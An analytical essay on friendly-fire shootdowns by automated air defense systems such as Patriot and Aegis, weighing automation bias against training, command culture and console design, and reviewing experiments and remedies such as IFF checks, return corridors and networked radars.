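In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people at the base, and watching crews train and operate.

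Hawley concluded that Patriot's culture emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The problem had begun years earlier, when designers automated as much as they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 then persuaded many users that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

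After that war, the Army gave its Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. It tended to put inexperienced people at the most important consoles in the battery and the battalion. Training was mostly rote drills, and a soldier who performed them correctly was considered ready to join a crew. Such a soldier could be fast and accurate in familiar situations without having practiced recognizing unfamiliar ones. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

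The findings are credible partly because few outsiders have had this kind of access to the inquiries and the crews. Hawley had also described the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That makes Hawley's account stronger evidence than an explanation developed only after the accidents.

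However, the study was not designed to compare explanations. Vane had already described the problem as a lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation", and wanted to know how the Army had got into that situation, not to have each operator's actions analyzed again. The team did not compare crews with different training or count how many labels operators accepted or rejected. Hawley also had a theory to defend from the 1992 paper.

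Boredom and trust are separate problems, although Vane's question combined them. Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a system for hours when nothing unusual happens, and that they then need time to understand the situation before they can intervene. This would slow down even an operator who distrusted the computer. Boredom probably wasn't the main reason for the Tornado's loss, because the crew that shot it down was paying attention. They noticed the symbol, challenged the track by IFF and fired within about a minute, but they had been trained to draw the wrong conclusion.

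Hawley says the crews showed automation bias, but also that they did what the Army had trained them to do, and these claims are hard to reconcile. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that when procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization's decision is at fault, not the individual's bias. By that standard, most of Hawley's evidence suggests that command was at fault.

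*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias more broadly, as any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”* from CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the study, lists users, technical design and organizations as three levels at which to understand the bias. This broader definition helps in finding everything that contributed to an accident. But if training and console design both count as parts of automation bias, attributing an accident to automation bias no longer explains why the operator complied.

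### Experiments on trust in identification aids

Experimenters know which labels are wrong, so they can count how often people accept those labels. But many studies measure something else, such as overall accuracy, trust, or how often people change their minds.

Some of the early work found too little trust as well as too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to decide, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even good aids. When the experimenters explained why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it.

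These results suggest that people trust a machine more if they have never seen it fail, as was the case for Patriot crews who trained without false alarms. The soldiers in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had seen false symbols and become suspicious, but they accepted the one that led to the shootdown partly because it did not resemble the false ones they knew.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid that, like IFF, could recognize a friend with a working transponder but labeled everyone else "unknown". Twenty-four participants used it in a simulated combat task. The experimenters varied its reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others. This suggests that some unwarranted reliance comes from missing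 information, which an organization can supply.

A display can also show operators how reliable the machine's classification is. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested four displays that showed both a target's identity and the reliability of the identification aid. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined identity and reliability than when the two appeared separately. In a second experiment, participants saw each scene only briefly, and some of the displays' advantages appeared only when the aid was less reliable.

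*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* is a much smaller study, in which 12 serving military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid. They wore goggles that dimmed their vision by different amounts, and the aid was right either every time or 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. But reliability would have an effect even if soldiers used the aid perfectly sensibly, because a less reliable aid gives them worse information.

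### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment used a task closer to air defense. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants compared each aircraft's wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

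Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. The experimenters gave right and wrong advice equally often, so the advice should have contradicted a participant's first answer about half of the time. If participants changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

This may not be automation bias. Participants were right only 53 percent of the time in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, and guessing would have given 50 percent. A person who is almost guessing loses little by following an adviser, especially one described as thoroughly tested. The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants had no way of knowing that. The main measure also doesn't distinguish changes to the right answer from changes to the wrong one.

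Some of the results are consistent with people relying on the AI reasonably. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every round wrong. People changed their answers most often when the adviser was a thoroughly tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human.

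Horowitz and Kahn put more weight on people's background in AI. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that participants with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign participants' level of knowledge, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

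### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. For part of the analysis, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. This comes closer to measuring automation bias, because anyone who followed wrong advice in those rounds did so despite good evidence against it.

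Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9 percent. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

These rates probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. There were only two possible answers, so participants who first answered wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice changed about one in ten of the cadets' right answers and one in three of the civilians'.

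The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than over-reliance. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include advice that agreed with the cadet's first answer, which the paper describes excluding. With 236 cadets in five rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials before any exclusion, and the analysis has 516. About half of these would have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of them as rejections. Most of those cadets had probably given the right answer already and kept it.

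The cadets' better results may not be due to military training. They were also better at the task, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians did. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's skill accurately. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested. The experiment provides little evidence of automation bias in either group, if the term means a special deference to machines. The F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had likewise accepted a person's mistaken identification.

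| Study | Participants | Main measure | Does it count agreement with wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Students | Trust in an aid and reliance on it | Partly, since reliance on a poor aid includes its mistakes |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 participants | Readiness to shoot | Not directly |
| Neyedli and colleagues | Participants in two simulated combat experiments | Reliance, and ability to tell friend from enemy | Not directly |
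| *The Effects of Degraded Vision* | 12 military police soldiers | Decisions to fire | Not separately |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Changed answers after any advice | Not in the main measure |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Changed answers, and wrong advice followed | Yes, in the easier rounds |

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given serving air defense crews wrong labels under a time limit. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied the related problem of controlling uncrewed combat aircraft that fly alongside fighters. It is hard to predict how serving crews would compare with cadets, because experience does not always protect people from automation's mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more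 likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots more often missed problems that the automation had failed to report.

### Was it reasonable to believe the missile symbol?

A crew can reasonably fire at a track whose label is probably wrong if ignoring a correct label would do much more harm than a mistaken shot. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had thought a real anti-radiation missile would kill five times as many people as a mistaken shot, any chance above one in six that the missile was real would have justified firing. The crew also lacked the data link and the extra IFF codes that might have provided other evidence.

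It is harder to establish how often the label was right. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign (82 percent) were against real ballistic missiles, but this counts only the symbols on which Patriot units fired. If crews ignored many false symbols, the label was less reliable than that. Reliability also varied by missile type. Every symbol for an anti-radiation missile in that war was wrong, so Patriot's success at recognizing ballistic missiles was not a good reason for a crew to trust those symbols.

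The crew could not have known this, and the Army had not warned them about the classification errors in earlier tests. Their decision may therefore have been reasonable given their beliefs, which were wrong because of what the Army had and had not taught them.

Reasonable reliance can also explain why operators become complacent when a system is accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a label is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes 20 seconds. An operator would need about 33 minutes of checking, on average, to find one mistake. Those checks are worthwhile on a quiet night because a mistake could kill a friendly pilot, but they may be impossible during a raid.

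This explanation is weaker when contrary evidence was close at hand. The crew of USS *Vincennes* had the airliner's correct altitude on their consoles but believed it was descending. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat this as rejection of a correct machine, but they go too far in stating that the Aegis system had identified the aircraft as an airliner. Its computer had recorded a climb and a civil code, and a sailor had supplied the label. The case shows that stress can lead a crew to disregard accurate computer data as well as to accept a wrong label.

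### How time pressure limits the evidence

A crew with less time can check fewer things. Suppose that reading a track's speed and height takes 10 seconds, repeating an IFF challenge takes 10, and reaching another unit by radio takes 40. A crew that can wait a minute can do all three, but one that must fire within 25 seconds can do only the first two.

The quickest checks mostly reuse evidence the software has already used, so they are the most likely to agree with its classification. Another unit's radar, radio contact with the pilot or a list of returning flights could reveal a misclassification, but these take longer to consult. So even an operator with no preference for confirming evidence would mostly find evidence that supports the classification.

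An operator who prefers to check evidence that fits their expectations will do worse. Someone who expects a missile may look at the track's heading, which fits, and not at its speed, which might not. The operator may eventually check the speed if they have a minute, but with ten seconds, the heading may be all they check.

A crew can also check the machine's classification by waiting for more evidence, which the British inquiry thought would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting requires no extra equipment and no call to anyone, but a crew under time pressure loses the evidence it would provide.

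A wrong label can also make a crew think it has less time than it does. An object 30 kilometers away will arrive in two minutes at 250 meters a second, a plausible speed for a returning jet, but in 30 seconds at 1,000 meters a second. If the crew assumes the higher speed because the display shows a missile symbol, it may fire before it needs to. The operator could correct this mistake by calling up the track's actual speed, but would have to think of doing so.

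There is little direct evidence on how much time pressure matters in this task. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both shorter time limits and aircraft whose features were harder to see, so either could have caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn thought earlier research had firmly established the effect of time limits, and did not set out to test it.

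People can make this kind of mistake even when they have enough time. The F-15 pilots in 1994 could have made a second pass, and investigators found that the crew of USS *Gettysburg* had time to prevent their shots in 2024. In such cases, people act on how much time they believe they have, which depends on what they have been told to expect.

### What the console allowed

Bode and Watts argue that automation has turned air defense operators from active controllers into passive supervisors whose roles are "minimal but impossibly complex". They say operators have real control over a decision to fire only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation outside, and can question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not meet the first two conditions, so they had little basis for questioning the system.

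The 2003 cases involved different design problems. Hours before the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery in automatic mode fired at a false track. The crew had no time to override the system, so their trust in it or lack of courage isn't needed to explain that shot. In the F/A-18's case, a preparatory order led to a launch because the battery was in automatic mode.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, so a lack of ways to intervene explains less in that case. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 also used Patriot and could examine the flight data, which suggests that the design slowed challenges to a classification but did not prevent them. A delay of a few seconds may still be decisive when a crew has only ten seconds to act.

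Showing why the software chose a label may help some operators question it and lead others to trust it too much. For the Tornado, the console might have listed a steep descent, a path toward the radar, a speed within the range for missiles and no IFF reply. An operator who knew that a landing jet with a broken transponder could meet all four criteria would have had a reason to wait, but one who did not might have seen four independent signs of a missile. Dzindolet's students likewise trusted an aid more when they knew why it might err, whether or not the aid deserved that trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

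### The costs of hesitation

An operator who hesitates over a real missile may die, or may survive and have to explain the delay. In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed and reprimanded the ship's captain, who had not fired at the jet. When USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner a year later, the Navy disciplined nobody aboard. A captain who compared the two cases would have had reason to think the Navy punished holding fire more severely than firing by mistake.

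Mistaken shootdowns are sometimes punished. An Army board recommended a reprimand over the F/A-18, and an Indian court martial ordered an officer's dismissal after the loss of the Mi-17 at Srinagar. But in 2003 a Patriot crew's training and rules both favored firing early. Holding fire would have meant going against both because of doubts about the machine's classification, which nobody had trained the crew to question.

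Rank can have a similar effect. At Tower 22 in Jordan, the night watch did not feel empowered to make important decisions, and several people around *Gettysburg*'s captain did not press information they had. In both cases, people had to persuade a superior or act without one, which takes longer than agreeing. Crews can resist this pressure, as the officers at the southern Patriot battery did when they delayed even after receiving an order to launch.

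Later testing of Patriot suggests that operators need the skill to tell which labels are wrong, as well as a willingness to doubt the system. According to Hawley, the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. If blind trust had been the main problem, operators should then have done much better. But in the 2006 software test, Hawley found that units completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and many of the human problems of 2003 returned. This evidence is not conclusive, because the software and the network were still producing errors that could have misled skilled crews too.

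The command explanation has the strongest support in the Tornado case, and reasonable reliance complements it. The inquiry and Hawley both found that crews had learned to trust the system, and this crew had almost no other evidence to weigh against it. Automation bias may have contributed, but nobody has shown that the crew would have ignored good contrary evidence. In the F/A-18 case, the design of the automatic mode was more important.

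### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could put trained crews in a simulator, show them a friendly jet that the software has labeled a missile, and change one condition at a time.

| Explanation | Condition to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Whether the wrong label comes from software or from another crew of known, equal reliability | Crews accept it more often from software, even when they can see good evidence against it |
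| Reasonable reliance | Whether crews know the true error rate and can consult an independent source | Crews challenge the label much more often once they have this information |
| Design | Whether one action shows the track's data and holds fire | Crews with the same training and information challenge the label more often |
| Command | Whether orders and training reward a quick shot or a justified delay | Crews with the same equipment and information challenge the label more often |

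The experimenter should also vary the time limit, for example using ten seconds, one minute and three minutes. If crews accept wrong labels at ten seconds but reject them at three minutes, they can recognize the error but need time to do it. If they accept them even at three minutes with good contrary evidence on the screen, automation bias becomes a much better explanation. Each session would also need some correct labels, so that the experimenter could tell whether crews were getting better at finding mistakes or just holding fire more often.

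An experiment that measured how often crews accept wrong labels would be difficult to run on a useful scale. The wrong labels would have to be rare, because crews who see many of them will start looking for them. If each crew saw only one, and a change in training cut the acceptance rate from 20 percent to 10, the experimenter would need about 200 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By McCarthy's count, the United States had 40 Patriot fire units in the 2003 campaign. Researchers would probably have to test the same crews many times over several months, with long stretches in which every label was correct.

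Accident files don't show whether crews reject most wrong labels or almost none. Even a few months of records from exercises and operations could show this, if they included every object the system labeled a missile, how long the label lasted, what the operator checked, whether the crew fired and what the object turned out to be.

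## What reduces misidentification and what each remedy costs

Most of the evidence for remedies comes from accident inquiries. An inquiry can establish that a remedy would probably have saved one aircraft, but not how many attackers the same remedy would let through elsewhere. A check made after a hostile symbol appears also uses seconds the missile crew may not have, whereas one made hours before an aircraft approaches a battery takes none of the crew's time.

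### Finding a dead transponder early

After takeoff, a controller can challenge an aircraft in every IFF mode the batteries will use and tell the pilot whether it replied. Testing on the ground isn't enough, since the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 passed a ground test but apparently never replied in the air. With a check after takeoff, its crew would probably have known that they needed the procedures for returning without IFF.

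The controller also has to tell the missile crews the result of an IFF check. At Srinagar, people at the base knew that helicopters often flew with IFF off, so a check would have helped little unless they passed the result to the battery.

The 2003 campaign had about 41,000 flights in 30 days. At that pace, a 30-second check on each flight would take about 11 hours of controllers' time a day across all the airfields. No armed force appears to have published how many faults such checks catch. If they caught half, and the aircraft with those faults then avoided the batteries, a missing reply would become twice as strong a sign of an attacker, so the check would help crews recognize enemies as well as friends.

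A transponder can also fail later in the flight, which is why the British wanted a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The warning needs its own power supply and some way to detect a wrong key, which the Mode 4 caution light lacks. It must also give few false warnings. If one flight in 100 has a real fault and two in 100 get a false warning, two-thirds of the warnings will be false, and pilots may start to ignore them. Neither remedy detects a fault in the interrogator, like the one aboard USS *Gettysburg*.

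### Return corridors and missile arcs

Planners can also keep friendly aircraft away from batteries, or at least tell pilots where the batteries are. A pilot who knows a battery's missile arc, the area its missiles can reach, can fly around it or call ahead before entering it with a broken transponder. The Tornado's return route did not take missile arcs into account.

Corridors have a mixed record because they work only if the missile crew knows about them too. The battery that shot down the Tornado could not easily see the return route, and *Gettysburg*'s watch team did not understand the plan for the jets' return. Showing the corridor and its open times on the crew's own display would have helped in both cases.

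Following a corridor uses extra fuel and time. A 60-kilometer detour takes a jet four minutes at 250 meters a second, which may be too long for a pilot with battle damage. An enemy who learns the route can send a weapon along it. An enemy who captures a map of missile arcs can tell roughly where the batteries are, and these maps become misleading when a battery moves.

### Narrower criteria and better displays

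Engineers can narrow the classification criteria to the missiles an enemy has. Suppose broad criteria mislabel eight friendly flights in 1,000 as missiles and narrow ones mislabel one. Over 41,000 flights, the narrow criteria would prevent 287 false missile labels. But if they also recognized only 90 percent of real anti-radiation missiles instead of 99 percent, crews would miss nine more of every 100 fired at them. Crews in Iraq in 2003 faced none, but another enemy might fire many. A sensible compromise is to keep both sets of criteria in the software and switch to the broad one if an unexpected missile appears, though the first such missile might hit before the switch.

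A display can show the crew why the software chose a label and how often such labels are wrong. People in experiments relied on an identification aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. Such a symbol takes almost no time to read, but it needs an accurate reliability figure for each type of missile, because Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles would have misled the crew that shot down the Tornado. Engineers also cannot measure the local error rate before the war starts, so the display would need updates from units in the field.

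### When a second check fits

A commander can require a second source of identification before a crew fires. That source needs to be one that would not repeat the first one's mistake, such as a different type of radar or a controller who has spoken to the pilot. The requirement also has to be harder to bypass than the standby setting on Patriot launchers was in 2003.

Whether the crew has time for a check depends mainly on how far away they first detect the missile and how fast it is flying. Armed forces keep their timings secret, so this example uses assumed numbers. A ship's radar mounted 20 meters above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 10 meters until it is about 30 kilometers away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The example assumes that the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away, the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far, and the system needs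 15 seconds to build the track and prepare the launch.

| | Slow missile, detected at 30 km | Fast missile, detected at 30 km | Fast missile, detected at 100 km by an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 m/s | 750 m/s | 750 m/s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 100 seconds | 33 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Time left to decide | 80 seconds | 13 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Read the track's speed and height (10 seconds) | Fits | Barely fits | Fits |
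| Call another unit by radio (40 seconds) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Do both and repeat the IFF challenge (60 seconds) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

A strict rule requiring a radio call would keep the crew from firing in time at the fast missile detected at 30 kilometers. Against the slow missile, the crew has time to make all three checks and fire once. If it takes 15 seconds to see that an interceptor has missed and launch another, the crew can fire a second time after the 40-second radio call alone, but not after the full 60 seconds of checks. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, losing the second shot raises the chance that the missile gets through from 4 percent to 20 percent.

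A better rule would require the second source whenever there is time to consult it. The console could count down to the last moment when a shot would still work. The countdown would have to use the track's measured speed, because one based on the missile label would rush the crew when that label is wrong.

### Mass attacks

The main argument against adding human steps is that operators may not keep up when many missiles arrive together. Suppose 20 missiles appear within a minute and one operator needs 10 seconds to check each, so only six are checked in that minute. In semi-automatic mode, the other 14 get through because nobody has authorized a shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at them without anyone checking whether they are missiles.

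Hawley, who is otherwise critical of Patriot's automation, accepts this argument for large ballistic missile attacks. In such an attack, an operator who distrusts the system and interferes too much can do as much damage as one who trusts it blindly. The Defense Science Board also thought heavy missile attacks would require Patriot to operate largely automatically. Patriot operated this way in 2003, when eight of its nine engagements of ballistic missiles were clear successes and the ninth probably was. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

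But nine missiles in 30 days is not a mass attack, and neither the Tornado nor the F/A-18 was shot down during one. For most of that campaign, the coalition accepted the risks of automatic operation without needing its full speed. A commander could reserve automatic mode for large raids and keep friendly aircraft out of the area while that mode is on.

Limiting automatic mode to ballistic missiles protects friendly aircraft less than it seems to, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed. The commander may also be unable to clear the sky of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to require Patriot to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. If drones, missiles and returning fighters are all in the air, the commander has to decide whether it would be worse to shoot down a friendly aircraft or to let an enemy weapon through.

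### A wider picture for every battery

Earlier detection eases this conflict by giving the crew more time without delaying the shot. It is one purpose of the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars, launchers and command posts that used to work separately. According to DOT&E, soldiers in an engagement operations center direct Patriot and Sentinel radars and Patriot launchers over a shared network, which relays extend to distant units. A crew can therefore use a track from another unit's radar.

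Such a network would have helped the battery that shot down the Tornado, since another radar might have tracked the jet all the way back from Iraq. But IBCS cannot get a reply from a dead transponder, and it can spread one radar's false label to every connected unit. A battery that loses its links to the network may also be as isolated as that one was, with a crew that has less practice at working alone.

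The Army finished the first full operational test in October 2022, after 14 months and three missile flights. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the testing was adequate, but the findings are in a classified report that recommended correcting several deficiencies. The Army approved full-rate production in April 2023. According to a later edition, a test campaign that November was not sufficient to judge effectiveness because the simulation of a new radar was immature. The Army still had to demonstrate that it had corrected the earlier deficiencies.

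A follow-on test began in June 2025. According to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, it culminated on 2 October 2025 in a flight in which soldiers successfully used IBCS against two maneuvering cruise missiles. But DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the test was not over. Problems with the simulated threats had delayed the start and forced the Army to repeat part of the work, and DOT&E planned to classify its assessment. The test was supposed to inform the decision to field IBCS in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, but the Army was already sending hardware to both regions, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025).

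ASDNews also reports that IBCS has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. Even if the tests were a fair sample of combat, 32 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. The published accounts describe hitting targets, but none gives the number of friendly aircraft that IBCS mislabeled. The follow-on test included sustained operations with live aircraft, which could provide that number, but no such number is public.

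### Patriot crews after 2003

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a "poor match" for the 2003 war. It wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which meant changing the software, displays and training together. In a passage quoted by Hawley, the Board also asked for confusing training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An instructor might display a landing jet as a missile without warning the crew. The exercise should also include simulated missiles that are correctly identified, or the crew may learn only to hold fire.

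The Army tried several of these changes together in its 2006 software test. The larger battalion command post was supposed to take over the decision to fire. Hawley said it would succeed only if it improved the crew's understanding enough to make their decisions more accurate, and did so quickly enough. Fratricides were still too frequent, but the test could not properly show whether either condition was met because the crews were poorly trained. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. These problems were nevertheless mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

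Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had also added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to query the system about a label. These changes address the failures fairly directly. But courses and unit training were not much longer than before, most of the new material was simply added to an old curriculum, and soldiers still left console duty before they became truly proficient.

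It is hard to say how much the changes helped, because Hawley gives no error rates from before and after, and several changes came at once. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, which suggests that teaching crews to query a label is not enough if they lack the experience to interpret the answer. Fixing this mostly requires time, because the Army would have to train crews longer and keep soldiers in the same job for years, which conflicts with its normal practice of moving them on.

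### Cease-fire calls and the Navy's corrections

After a crew fires on a friendly aircraft, someone who recognizes the mistake can still stop the next shot and sometimes abort a missile already in flight. The warning has to reach the person firing within seconds, because an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters a second reaches an aircraft 20 kilometers away in 20 seconds. *Gettysburg*'s second launch came only about a minute after the first.

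A navy could let anyone on the air defense circuit call a halt, and require the firing ship to acknowledge the call and hold fire while an officer checks. This would give everyone on the circuit the veto that superiors have under command by negation. A mistaken call could protect an attacker, since a missile flying at 250 meters a second comes 7.5 kilometers closer during a 30-second pause. An enemy might also imitate the call, but authenticating it would use up some of the time it is meant to save. Holding the next launch for a few seconds during authentication seems a reasonable compromise, unless a missile has nearly reached the ship.

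The Navy has concentrated on training and on its Aegis corrections, which have cost more than $55 million. In December 2025, a senior surface warfare officer told TWZ and other reporters that the Navy had worked aggressively to fix the IFF software and was "on a path" to clear the remaining problems. The work was apparently still unfinished a year after the shots. The officer also mentioned 15 initiatives across the Navy's combat training organization but did not say what they were.

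Repairing the IFF fault should make a missing reply much stronger evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, and it takes no crew time during combat. To fix the lack of integrated training that U.S. Fleet Forces Command identified, the ships need to train together at sea, since classroom courses for individual crews would not address it. That training takes the ships away from other missions.

The Navy does not appear to have published tests of the software corrections or the 15 initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their own practices, according to Air Force Times. Investigators found that accounts of the shootdown had spread on social media because the jet's crew were upset that nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another.
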